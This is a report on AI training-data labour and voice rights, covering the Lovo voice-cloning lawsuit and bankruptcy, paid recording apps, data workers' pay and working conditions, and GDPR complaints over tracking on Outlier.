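On the contract claim, Lovo argued that the messages left out important terms and did not identify everyone involved. New York law generally requires a written contract for a promise that can't be completed within a year, and a promise never to use a recording for anything else has no end date. The judge found that the messages could be enough because they covered the recordings, the price and the restrictions, and that the buyers' screen names could count as signatures. This helps freelancers, who often agree terms by chat with people whose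 real names they don't know.

Lovo also relied on Fiverr's terms of service, which gave the buyer full copyright in most delivered work but had a separate paragraph for voice-overs. Under that paragraph, the basic price bought the right to use a recording forever for almost any purpose except commercials. A buyer who wanted to promote a product had to pay for an extra package, which Lovo conceded it had not bought. The judge thought the voice-over paragraph could plausibly override the general rule, which would leave the actors with their copyrights and Lovo with a limited licence.

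That limited licence might still have allowed Lovo to train an AI model, because training a model is not the same as making a commercial. But the actors had asked how their recordings would be used, and Judge Oetken found it plausible that the buyers' answers had narrowed the licence further, to academic research for Lehrman's recordings and test scripts for Sage's. An actor who sold similar recordings without asking could be in a much weaker position. Oetken left the final interpretation of the terms for later, partly because it may depend on whether the parties accepted Fiverr's terms before or after they exchanged the messages.

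New York's publicity law forbids using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that because lawmakers had added a section about digital replicas of dead people, they must have meant to leave out replicas of living people. The judge disagreed. New York's highest court had already held in 2018 that a computer-generated image could count as a person's portrait, so lawmakers had no need to mention living people again. He saw no good reason to treat voices differently, and he didn't think Lovo could avoid the law by giving the voices fictitious names.

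Timing was a more serious problem for the actors, who had only one year to sue under this law. Lovo had first published the voices well over a year before they sued. A new publication can restart the one-year period, however, and the judge thought this might apply because the software kept producing new speech in the actors' voices. If other courts accept this argument, a company that sells voice clones may face new claims for as long as its customers use them.

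The consumer claim concerned Lovo's promise to give its subscribers full commercial rights. The judge reasoned that subscribers who used the cloned voices could also be liable under the publicity law, so what they received was worth less than what Lovo had promised. The actors could sue over this as competitors who had lost business. This protects voices indirectly, but it gives businesses a reason to ask where a synthetic voice came from before they use it.

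Trademark law was a poor fit because a trademark identifies who is behind a product, and the actors' clients were paying for the voice itself. The judge drew on an earlier case about a calendar with photographs of the baseball player Babe Ruth, in which the court treated the photographs as the calendar's contents, not as a sign of who made it. He also worried that the actors' argument would let them sue a new actor who naturally sounded like them.

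Under federal copyright law, a new recording that imitates an older one doesn't infringe the older one's copyright, however good the imitation is. Sage could therefore sue over the clip of her real voice, but neither actor could use copyright against the clones, even though a clone can do far more damage to an actor's career than a short clip in an investor presentation. Allowing copyright claims against the clones would have meant recognizing copyright in the sound of a voice, and the judge thought the publicity law was better suited to the problem.

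The actors alleged that Lovo used their recordings to train Genny, but this claim failed because they did not explain what training was or which of their rights it infringed. The judge said it might be straightforward to add this explanation. He did not rule on fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission, because Lovo had raised it in a single sentence with no real argument. The decision therefore does not settle whether companies may train on voice recordings.

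### Lovo's bankruptcy

The lawsuit stopped before the judge could return to that question. According to Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026), on May 27, 2026 the company filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee normally sells the company's assets to pay its creditors. The judge's order, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Berkeley-based AI company Lovo files for bankruptcy* (2026), put the case on hold and cancelled all its deadlines. The actors had filed a new complaint on July 31, 2025, and a hearing on Lovo's request to dismiss the revised training claim was less than three weeks away.

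Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. The liabilities estimate can hardly include much for the actors' claims. The assets are also small, particularly if the actors end up representing a class of people whose voices Lovo used.

The case still appeared to be on hold in early December 2026. No court has decided whether Lovo broke its promises, whether the messages overrode Fiverr's terms, whether training Genny on the recordings infringed copyright, or whether the actors can represent anyone else. It is also unclear who will end up with Lovo's software and recordings. The bankruptcy stay covers attempts to take control of the company's property as well as lawsuits against it, so the actors may find it hard to get their recordings back while it lasts.

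Other courts may reach the training question first. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that book narrators and others have accused Google and Meta of using their voices to develop AI systems or other voice technology. Both have asked federal judges to dismiss the claims. The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026) describes allegations that nine companies trained models on users' recordings without consent.

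Another lawsuit, brought by the radio presenter David Greene, concerns a voice in Google's NotebookLM, a research tool that can generate podcast-style discussions. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that a California judge rejected Google's attempt to end the case. As in the Lovo case, the ruling allows the claims to continue but doesn't establish that they are true.

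### Paid conversations with strangers

A vendor can avoid the kind of deception alleged against Lovo by telling people from the start that it is collecting AI training data. Babel Audio did this in the title of its job listing, *English Conversation Partner for AI Training*, which offered people in the US and Canada $17.50 per recorded hour for unscripted conversations. Each conversation lasted 15 minutes and paid a participant about $4.40.

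The two participants chose a topic together. Babel Audio's *English Conversation Specialist for AI Training (Remote)* suggested talking about a hobby, a challenge at work or something they had changed their mind about. Lapowsky, writing for Bloomberg, describes anonymous strangers who vent, confess and role-play for the recordings. These conversations probably sound more natural than scripted ones, but they may also contain things participants wouldn't want a listener to connect with them.

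Babel Audio offered $50 per recorded hour for five-minute video conversations, or about $4.20 per conversation. The higher rate makes sense because video also shows the participant's face. Both rates covered only recorded time, so setting up or waiting for a partner would presumably reduce participants' actual hourly earnings.

People who answer these advertisements know they are helping to train AI, whereas Lehrman and Sage say they did not know. But Babel describes its purpose as training "the next generation of AI", which could include a speech recogniser, a general voice generator or a system that clones voices. Participants would have to check the detailed agreement to learn which uses they were allowing and whether they could withdraw later.

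The Recording Club seems better in this respect, since it offers speakers a contract in plain English and will pay for a lawyer to read it. Its typical fee also works out at about $130 per recorded hour, more than seven times Babel's rate for audio. The comparison is slightly unfair to Babel, because the Recording Club's fee covers time when nobody is recording and a licence to use one voice at length. Still, it suggests that buyers will pay much more for a single consistent voice than for a few minutes each from many people.

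### Paid phone calls

Neon Mobile, an app that became popular in September 2025, paid people to let it record their phone calls. Infopackets' *App Pays Users to Record Their Voice Calls* gives the rates as 30 cents a minute ($18 an hour) for calls to other Neon users and 15 cents a minute ($9 an hour) for other calls, with a limit of $30 a day. People might have made these calls anyway. According to Malwarebytes' *Neon App pays users to record their phone calls, sells data* (2025), Neon's stated purpose was to sell the recordings to AI companies for developing, training, testing and improving their models.

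Neon's terms gave the company an exclusive, irrevocable, worldwide licence to sell users' recordings, make new works from them and pass these rights on to other companies. This licence was far broader than training a speech recogniser required. Users who thought they were helping software understand ordinary speech had also given Neon the right to sell their recordings for other purposes.

iDrop News' *This App Records and Sells Your Calls* reports Neon's claims that it recorded only the user's side of a call unless both people used Neon, removed names and numbers, and sold recordings only to vetted companies. Even with names removed, friends could recognise the speaker, and a buyer with the right software could clone the voice. The user's half of a call can also reveal a good deal about the other person, who was not being paid.

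The app soon went offline. TechRadar's *This viral app paid users to sell their private phone calls* reports that a security flaw had let anyone access other users' phone numbers, transcripts and recordings. Permission to sell recordings to AI companies didn't cover this exposure, and careful vetting of buyers would not have prevented it.

### Can a speaker take a recording back?

A vendor that has the only copy of a recording can delete it. Once it has sold copies, it has to ask every buyer to delete theirs and may have no right to insist. Neon's licence was irrevocable, so users could not withdraw permission for calls it had already recorded. Malwarebytes also warned that deleting the app was not enough to stop new recordings unless users closed their accounts too.

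A developer can delete a recording from its files and leave it out of the next model, but this does not remove the recording's influence from a model already trained on it. The surest remedy is to retrain that model without the recording, which few developers would want to do for one speaker. Researchers are working on ways to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model, but checking that nothing remains is difficult. A promise to delete a speaker's data may therefore cover only the audio files.

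A company can withdraw a clone more easily if it stores each one as a separate voice, because it can then remove that voice from its product, as Lovo said it had done with Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman. But the actors also allege that Lovo used Lehrman's recordings to train Genny more broadly, and removing Kyle Snow wouldn't undo any such training or affect audio that customers had already made. The actors estimate that customers may have used Lehrman's cloned voice in hundreds of thousands of projects, and neither he nor Lovo could realistically trace them all.

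## How annotations, preference ratings and rubrics are produced

People who label data, compare answers or write rubrics are paid for their judgement. That judgement is of little use to a developer unless they understand the instructions and have enough time to follow them, and both depend largely on how the vendor runs the project.

### Getting onto a project

*You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), the English original of the 凤凰网 feature, describes how Mercor recruited Katya, the worker who wrote criteria for an unnamed client. She had moved from journalism to content marketing, then found that AI had automated much of the work. An advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour led her to Mercor's site, where an AI interviewer named Melvin asked her specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later Mercor offered her work, provided she signed a contract, submitted to a background check and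 installed monitoring software.

Many vendors also test applicants. Mercor promised a three-minute AI interview followed by a brief paid assessment in *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, a job listing for graduates. But in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of US data workers, 53% of respondents were not paid for the time they spent on qualification tests. One worker, who had used several platforms including Scale AI's Outlier, pointed out that people can pass an unpaid test and then never get any tasks.

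An AI interviewer costs very little to run, so a vendor has little reason to stop interviewing when it has enough people. One applicant, Katya, applied for dozens of projects and got three. The Pulitzer Center (2025), a journalism nonprofit, counted more than 5,770 jobs that the platform Mindrift advertised between mid-March and mid-July 2025. Many people who had already joined were waiting weeks or months for a task during that time, so some of the advertisements may have been filling a waiting list.

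### Guidelines and the task screen

A new worker reads the guidelines, perhaps takes a short course, and then opens a web page that shows the item, some questions about it and often a timer.

Annotation can be very detailed. A former online tutor whom Dzieza calls Ernest listened to minute-long clips of dialogue at a tenth of normal speed and marked, to the millisecond, when each person started and stopped speaking. He assumed he was helping chatbots hold a natural conversation, but he didn't know for certain.

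Some preference tasks involve search results rather than chatbots. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google searches for the vendor Telus, sees results from two versions of the search algorithm side by side and ranks them by how well they meet the user's needs. On chatbot projects, some requests come from real users. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports on leaked documents about people who read ChatGPT users' prompts, which can include sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models.

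The preference task below is fictional but uses a common format.

| Part of the task | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Request | In two sentences, explain to a seven-year-old why the sky is blue |
| Answer A | Sunlight is made of lots of colours. Air bounces the blue part around more than the red part. That means blue light reaches your eyes from all over the sky. |
| Answer B | The sky is blue because it reflects the sea. That's why it looks grey when the sea is stormy! |
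| Scale | 1 (A is much better) to 7 (B is much better), with 4 for a tie |
| Worker's rating | 2 |
| Worker's reason | A is one sentence too long, but it is correct. B keeps to the limit and gets the science wrong. |

The worker had to weigh a broken instruction against a false statement. Another worker who took the two-sentence limit very seriously might have chosen 5, so the guidelines should specify which fault matters more. The written reason shows a reviewer that the worker noticed both faults. A reward model trained only on the choice would need many similar comparisons to learn that accuracy matters more than length.

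### A rubric and a scored answer

Rubrics take much longer to write. Each task on Katya's first project, including its rubric, took several hours.

In another fictional example, a bakery owner asks a model for a short memo on whether to buy a $12,000 oven that would cut energy bills by $250 a month and last eight years. The memo recommends the oven because it would pay for itself in four years, half its expected life. It also includes an unsupported claim that the oven would raise sales by 10%.

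| Criterion | Points | True of this memo? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates that the savings repay the cost in four years | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Compares this with the oven's eight-year life | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Makes a clear recommendation | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Warns that the savings depend on energy prices | 2 | No | 0 |
| Includes an invented figure | −4 | Yes | −4 |
| Total | 13 available | | 7 |

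The memo scores 7 out of 13, or about 54%. Without the invented sales figure it would have scored 11, or about 85%.

Choosing the criteria and their weights takes most of the expertise. An accountant might object that a memo could earn full marks under this rubric without mentioning the cost of borrowing $12,000. A judge model can check each criterion quickly, but it will probably not detect that one is missing from the rubric.

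### Why demand moved to professional criteria

Once developers wanted tests for work other than programming, they needed people who knew that work. Most people can tell which of two emails reads better, but they may not know whether a contract protects the client or whether a financial forecast makes sense. Dzieza found advertisements for chefs, archivists, police sergeants and experts in "North American early to mid-teen humor".

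Better models also reduce the value of easy tasks. Some developers want rubrics only for requests that their model can't handle, so the worker first has to write a "stumper", a request that makes the model fail. A worker with a master's degree in linguistics had been submitting three or four rubrics a week, but late in 2025 he managed one at best. The model found the right papers even when he asked about obscure theories or languages. The project ended, and he had been out of work for five months when Dzieza's article appeared. Simple labels have presumably lost value too, since a developer has little need to buy labels that its own model can produce.

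Some workers do related jobs, such as grading rubrics that others wrote or writing "reasoning traces", which set out every step towards an answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. Mercor also runs "world-building" projects, in which a team of professionals role-plays an office and creates a hundred or more documents, for example about a fictional mining company's plan to enter the data-centre business. A second team then uses the documents to stump a model working inside the simulated company, and writes new rubrics for the tasks the model fails.

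### Time limits and review

Vendors usually set an expected time for each task. In the US survey, 69% of respondents had to meet these times, and more than half of them said the times were often too short to do the task accurately.

The time limit can also determine pay. A Telus worker described getting five minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours. If the check took ten minutes, Telus would pay for five. On some Outlier projects, an unfinished task expired and paid nothing. One project gave workers two hours to get an AI model to misbehave, and a worker who tried hard but failed could earn nothing for that time.

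AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with data workers, reports that Outlier sometimes let people continue past the limit at a lower rate. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions.

Some workers hide how long their tasks take. Chris, who used to draft episodes of an unscripted television show, switched off Mercor's tracking software while he read instructions and kept working unpaid when he went over the target time. He had seen colleagues admit to running over and disappear from the project the next day. Unpaid work like this also misleads the vendor, because workers appear in its records to have met a target that was too short.

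Finished work often goes to a reviewer, and vendors mix in gold questions to test the worker. The reviewer may know less than the person who did the task. A business specialist at Outlier said that a non-specialist had marked down their work, and that managers encouraged people to raise their average by doing more tasks instead of appealing. Other workers never learned why a reviewer had rejected their work, which made it hard to improve.

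### Pauses, pay cuts and removal

Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the money for a new apartment. Her next offer came at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes later. Her third project was nearly identical to the first but paid $8 an hour less, and she also had to stump the model in the same amount of time.

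People across the industry gave Dzieza a fairly convincing explanation for these interruptions. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and orders data from chemists. When the first batch arrives, work stops while the developer checks whether the data helped. The developer may then want slightly different data. If the new tasks take longer, the vendor's original quote is too low, so the vendor cuts pay or tells people to work faster. The developer may also decide it has enough data, or choose another vendor.

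So the pauses are partly a result of how developers do research. But the vendor decides who bears the cost, and it can easily pass it on to contractors because it has promised them no minimum hours.

Lindsay, an illustrator, was one of about 5,000 people tagging Instagram videos for Meta through Mercor at $21 an hour. In November 2025 Mercor ended the project early, citing "scope changes", and invited the workers to a new one called Nova. Nova was the same job at $16 an hour, which was 24% less and below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively hire in those states but would let people already on the project continue.

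Mercor's spokesperson told Dzieza that projects can extend, pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job. This is a reasonable description of contract work, but it doesn't explain why the same job came back under a new name at lower pay.

Platforms can remove workers without telling them. On Surge AI's platform, workers may log in to an empty task list, which they call "the dash of death". *I Work in Hollywood* (Fowler, 2026) describes a screenwriter's 20 contracts for five platforms in eight months. In a passage that Longreads quotes, she counts seven projects on four platforms that she was hired for and dismissed from between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give as much notice as possible.

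An automated flag may be enough to remove a worker. In the US survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. One Outlier worker appealed, got what looked like an automated reply, and returned only because a manager intervened three months later.

Dzieza counted three class actions by workers against Mercor in six months, all alleging that the company controls contractors so closely that it should treat them as employees. Surge AI and Scale AI have faced similar claims, and Scale was settling. If the workers are right, US law would generally entitle them to the minimum wage and overtime pay.

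### Advertised rates and ordinary pay

The comment that led Fowler to Mercor, quoted in *I Work in Hollywood*, promised writers $150 an hour and called it easy money. Some advertisements offer much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives rates from a Bloomberg report on specialist recruitment.

| Work | Hourly rate | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
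| Civil rights lawyer | Up to $400 | Advertised | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | Advertised | PYMNTS |
| Software engineer | Up to $120 | Advertised | PYMNTS |
| Generalist with a degree | $50–60 | Advertised | Mercor |
| Tagging Instagram videos | $21, then $16 | Project rate | Dzieza |
| US data workers of all kinds | $15 | Median that workers reported | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |

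The top advertised rate is about 27 times the median that US workers reported, but an hourly rate doesn't show how many hours are available. A lawyer who gets three hours a month at $400 an hour earns $1,200, while a worker who rates answers for 29 hours a week at $15 an hour earns about $1,900 a month. Some specialists do get plenty of work. One playwright told Dzieza of making $10,000 a month.

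Advertised pay also varies widely between vendors. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks public listings, compared roles open to US residents on December 4, 2026. In law, medicine and finance, the median advertised rate was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. The category is broad, so the jobs may have differed considerably, but an expert would still be wise to compare vendors before accepting an offer.

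### The survey of US data workers

The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questions on union members, then recruited people through social media and worker networks. The percentages are not reliable estimates for all US data workers, because workers with complaints may have been more likely to respond and both organisations campaign for better conditions. Some percentages also differ slightly within the report, which gives the share of independent contractors as both 19% and 23%.

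Respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. They earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week, which comes to about $22,600 over a full year. A quarter relied on public assistance such as Medicaid or help with food.

Independent contractors reported median pay of $20.50 an hour, compared with $14.60 for part-time employees. But 56% of contractors received no pay for training, compared with 10% of full-time employees. Two-thirds of all respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said their employer paid them when no tasks were available.

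Only 14% of the workers surveyed found their employer's standards for remaining in good standing completely clear, while 50% called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. A skewed sample would not easily explain this result. Even if workers who found the standards unclear were twice as likely to respond as the rest, they would still make up about 75% of all workers.

Only 15% of respondents called their training highly effective, and just 13% said they had always been adequately trained for their tasks. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas described a 97% accuracy target and guidelines that did not cover the range of answers people had to rate. Google once encouraged raters to skip specialised material they did not understand. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they did understand.

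### What an hour really pays

To find a worker's effective hourly pay, divide everything they earned by all the hours they spent, paid and unpaid.

John, a literature student in Brighton, joined Outlier at $15 an hour, a few cents above the UK minimum wage at the time. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. He earned $540 for 48 hours, or $11.25 an hour, which is 25% below the advertised rate. AlgorithmWatch doesn't report how long he waited for tasks, but six hours of unpaid waiting would have lowered his effective pay to $10 an hour.

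By the same calculation, a typical respondent to the US survey, who earns $435 for 29 paid hours and waits another eight hours without pay, makes about $11.76 an hour.

Waiting for tasks can fall somewhere between work and free time. On Katya's second project, workers rushed to claim tasks before they ran out, and she left meals whenever her phone made a sound. A vendor might still reasonably object to counting waiting time, since people can cook dinner or look after a child while they wait.

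Even a little unpaid time can push pay below the minimum wage if the law counts it as work. Gill earned $14 an hour in Missouri when the state's minimum wage was $13.75, so just over a minute of unpaid work per paid hour would have put him below it. Of the 22 survey respondents who had calculated their effective pay, 73% believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point. People who already suspected this were probably more likely to do the calculation.

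### Egypt and Bangladesh

*Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey that was posted as a task on the crowdwork platforms Microworkers and Clickworker and received 639 complete responses between May and September 2024. Respondents earned an average of $1.22 an hour, slightly above the Egyptian average of $1.01, but they made only $58.76 a month from platforms, far below the monthly minimum wage of about $147.

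Low hours explain much of this gap. Respondents averaged 12.3 hours a week on platforms, and at $1.22 an hour they would have needed about 28 hours to reach the minimum wage. Nearly half had another job, but about three-quarters depended on platform income to pay their bills. The figures also cover tasks such as liking posts on social media, so they don't measure pay for AI data alone.

Workers' pay could be slow to arrive. One worker who did tasks on Microsoft's UHRS platform waited 39 days while Clickworker held the payment, then until the start of the next month to move it from PayPal to a card. In the survey, 120 respondents had used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to get their pay.

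There is no comparable average for Bangladesh. For *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) interviewed 34 platform workers during eight months of fieldwork, and 15 of them did annotation. Most found jobs on Upwork or Fiverr, which took 20% of each payment. PayPal was not available, so workers also lost money to agents and currency conversion. One said clients offered him $10 for a $50 job because of where he lived. Another earned far more working through a profile in the name of a friend in the US, so clients cannot always trust the country shown on a profile.

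Workers had costs that an hourly rate leaves out. A man Rahman and Sultana call Abdullah did annotation, data entry and design, but had no computer and had rented a desk at a training centre for three years. He also worked part-time at a fuel station for about $90 a month. Twelve participants described automated penalties or bans with little explanation, similar to the suspensions US workers reported.

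### What workers value

Workers in all three countries also saw advantages in these jobs. Many US respondents valued remote work and flexible hours because they were ill, disabled or caring for someone. A contractor for GlobalLogic had caught COVID three times while working on a campus and felt safer at home. Others had made friends with colleagues they had never met in person. About a third of respondents reported a disability, but only three of the 42 people in the survey's figure on workplace adjustments had received an adjustment.

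In Egypt, a preference for working from home was an important motive after the need for money. In the Bangladeshi communities that Rahman and Sultana studied, people often saw platform work as a prestigious technology job. One worker valued his independence from a local job market where nepotism limited his chances, even though he doubted that the work would support him in the long run. Katya enjoyed experimenting with the models on her first project and said it was "like having a real job".

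Many US respondents wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved. Vendors could pay workers for tests, training and the extra time when tasks overrun, and still keep hours flexible, because none of this requires a fixed schedule. Mercor's paid assessment suggests that vendors can afford at least some of this.

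## What workers are told and what is recorded about them

Many workers know almost nothing about the clients, although vendors usually know a lot about the workers. Before taking a job, a worker might want to know whether it trains AI, who the client is, what the finished system will do, whether anyone can reuse or resell the data, and how the vendor will judge the work. A vendor may disclose only some of this, so calling a platform "transparent" is not very informative.

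### What workers find out

Vendors now often say that the work trains AI. AlgorithmWatch reports that John, the literature student in Brighton, found Outlier through an advertisement for training large language models. Babel Audio mentions AI training in its job titles. Saying so has little downside for vendors and probably attracts applicants.

A buyer who wants to copy a voice cheaply has more reason to hide that purpose. Lehrman and Sage allege that their Fiverr buyers hid it, and they sued after finding Lovo selling copies of their voices. Lovo says it had permission.

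Vendors are much more secretive about the client, except, it seems, in jobs where people work on one company's product for a long time. SOMO describes workers at GlobalLogic who were improving Google's Gemini models, and workers at Covalen in Dublin whose services for Meta include AI training. Workers who know who the client is can put pressure on it, as Appen's US workers did when they campaigned for higher pay on Google's project. But knowing the client doesn't protect them. SOMO cites media reports that GlobalLogic workers lost their jobs in 2025 after raising concerns about pay and conditions.

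Sometimes a task hints at what the system will do. Pulitzer Center's *How I Investigated the Gig Work Feeding the Global Surveillance Industry* (2024) describes tasks on the crowdwork platform Toloka that asked people to identify what passers-by were doing in camera footage for NTechLab, a surveillance company. Workers could probably guess that the task was related to surveillance, but not who would be watching or where. The African gig workers who unknowingly helped the US military had even fewer clues.

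Workers can also find that a job differs somewhat from its advertisement. Eastern Eye's *AI training under scrutiny as workers flag data scraping and ethical concerns* reports that Outlier contractors expected to help refine AI models, but that some tasks involved collecting material from social media and handling sensitive personal data. These workers had to consider other people's privacy as well as their own.

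Workers tend to be told only part of how their data will be reused. Neon's users could learn that AI companies would buy their calls, but not which ones, and Uber ruled out one use without naming its clients. The clauses that permit resale are in the contract, which few people read closely before a job that pays a few dollars.

Assessment standards should be the easiest thing for vendors to explain to workers, because vendors often set them. Yet most respondents to the US survey found those standards unclear. Workers can lose income if they don't know how the vendor measures quality, whereas being unaware of who the client is may trouble their conscience.

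### Is the agreement informed?

People often work without knowing the final use of what they make, though some would say that a worker who lacks this information has not really agreed to the work. A steelworker may not know whether the steel will go into a bridge or a tank, and few people would call the job contract uninformed.

The comparison with steelworkers works fairly well for someone who draws boxes around cars in photographs. It works less well for someone who records speech, because the product contains the worker's own voice. A steelworker also generally knows the employer's name and can find out who its customers are, while a worker on "Pillbox Bratwurst" has no information to start from.

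It also matters whether the information would change anyone's mind. The union CWA reports that in the survey of US data workers, 54% of respondents were concerned about AI's role in surveillance and 74% about disinformation. More than half believed they were training AI to replace other workers, and 36% believed it would replace them. Most of these people had kept doing the work, so general worries about AI don't make everybody quit. But some of them might still refuse a particular job for an army or a police force.

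It seems that workers can sometimes give informed agreement without knowing the client's name. A false answer to a direct question undermines their agreement, because the worker tried to find out and the buyer prevented it. Silence about a use that many people would refuse is nearly as bad. If a vendor says that it can't name the client and that the client may be military, a worker who accepts has at least agreed to a known uncertainty. That agreement is worth less if every other vendor offers the same terms and the worker needs the money.

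### Why clients want secrecy

A specification reveals weaknesses in the client's model, and competitors who learned the client's name would know whose model has them. A vendor could share the name with workers under a non-disclosure agreement, but a project may have thousands of contractors, any one of them could leak it, and the leaker can be hard to identify. The leaked documents about Project Lily suggest that promises of secrecy don't always hold.

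Non-disclosure agreements can also keep workers ignorant. Workers who can't discuss a project can't work out together who the client is, compare pay or ask each other about a confusing guideline. An agreement that covers everything about the job mainly protects the vendor from its own workers, since covering only the client's name and test questions would protect most of what a competitor could use.

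Another reason for secrecy is that knowing the developer's name may bias ratings. Someone who dislikes a company may mark down its chatbot without noticing. But the developer can avoid most of this bias by hiding which model wrote each answer, without hiding its own name. OpenAI's contractors on InstructGPT shared a chat room with the company, so they presumably knew whom they were working for. The risk of bias also ends once the workers have finished rating.

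The worry that workers will deliberately influence a model is harder to dismiss. A worker who knows that their choices will train a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has a reason to push it towards their own politics, and other people have a reason to pay them to do it. A handful of raters could have some effect, since very few people supplied most of Anthropic's early preference data. But a code name may not stop a determined rater, who could guess the client, since a few large companies buy most of this data, or push every model in the same direction. Asking several people to rate the same item would probably be better protection.

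### Naming the purpose but not the client

A vendor could tell workers what the data is for without saying who ordered it. For a recording job, it might say that the client is training a voice generator, will not clone individual speakers and may share the files with other companies. This would answer most of a speaker's questions while revealing very little to competitors, and it would not bias ratings towards any company.

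This works well when the system has one main use, but a chatbot can write poems or help plan a military operation, and its developer may not know in advance who will use it. Vendors also serve very different clients. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) mentions that the US Department of War raised the limit of its agreement with Scale from $100 million to $500 million in May 2026. This doesn't mean Outlier workers make data for the military, but a worker there could reasonably want to know whether their work is used that way.

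A purpose statement would therefore need to identify the type of client, at least when the client is a military, police or surveillance body, and the uses the contract rules out. The vendor would also have to tell workers if the purpose changed, which is difficult once it has delivered the data. Even then, the statement would not help a worker who objects to a particular company. The vendor could give that worker the client's name after the project ends, when most of the reasons for secrecy are weaker.

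On balance, telling workers the purpose addresses most of both concerns and places little burden on the client. Vendors that don't should have to explain why, particularly when they ask workers for images of their faces or recordings of their voices.

### Five complaints about Outlier

Vendors ask workers for a lot of information about themselves. *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), by the Vienna privacy group noyb, announced five complaints against Scale AI, which runs Outlier. The group filed them on October 27, 2026, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Each complaint concerns an individual worker and relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

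The complaints allege that third-party trackers ran while people worked. *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that one Dutch worker's network traffic, recorded on May 22, 2026, showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and several analytics firms. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that noyb also names TikTok and Facebook, and that noyb says the trackers sent out IP addresses, identifiers and details of the pages workers had open.

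One of the analytics tools, Fullstory, allegedly logged cursor movements and typing. With tools of this kind, a script on the page logs what the person does, and software later redraws the page and plays the log back like a video, so there is no need to film the screen. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, says researchers found that they could rebuild a whole work session this way. For a data worker, the log might include every false start in a written answer.

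To verify their identity, workers had to send identity documents and video of their faces to a company called Persona. The complaints say that these checks were invasive and that Outlier repeated them without explanation, though its privacy policy does say that checks happen at signup and periodically afterwards. The policy allows verification data to be kept for up to two years after a person last uses the platform.

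Outlier has a good reason to check who is working. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, with advertisements that show what looks like an Outlier dashboard. A single check at signup would not stop someone from selling their account later, so some repeat checks make sense. It is less clear whether every check needs facial measurements, or why Outlier could not tell workers what triggered it.

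Finally, according to Bot Mutiny, Outlier allegedly never replied to four people who requested their personal data between December 2025 and May 2026. The GDPR gives a company one month to respond, or three in complicated cases. By the time noyb filed the complaints, even the latest request was nearly five months old. This allegation should be the easiest to check, since it depends only on whether Scale has a copy of any reply.

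The group has also asked regulators to examine how Outlier assigns tasks. Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist who studied the platform for two years, told Reuters that workers described bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, or about one every seven minutes without sleep.

### How the researchers found the trackers

Much of the evidence comes from DiPLab, a Paris-based research programme on platform labour. Nag (2026) reports in *KI-selskap samler inn arbeidernes persondata*, a Norwegian newspaper article, that interviewees for the programme's report, published on October 15, often had to share biometric data.

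The researchers looked at network traffic. When a browser opens a page, it may contact dozens of servers besides the site's own, and it can save a list of its requests in a file. The file shows which companies the browser contacted, when, and sometimes what it sent. Workers can make such a file without the platform's help.

Hetzscholdt (2026), in *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*, says the study included about 35 interviews across 13 European countries, 94 annotation manuals, and network captures with 11 workers. ChatGPT-6 wrote that analysis, so the numbers may be wrong. If they are right, the sample is too small to show how common any experience is among Outlier's workers, who number more than 900,000 according to noyb. The small sample matters less for the trackers, because people who use the same website usually load much of the same code.

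A more important weakness is that network files can show that a browser sent data to LinkedIn, but not what LinkedIn did with it or, by themselves, whether the worker had agreed. EU law generally requires consent for trackers that a site doesn't need in order to work, and Outlier's cookie policy says it lets people choose. A regulator would have to compare the files with Scale's consent records and check how Scale had set up Fullstory, since companies can usually set such tools to ignore what people type.

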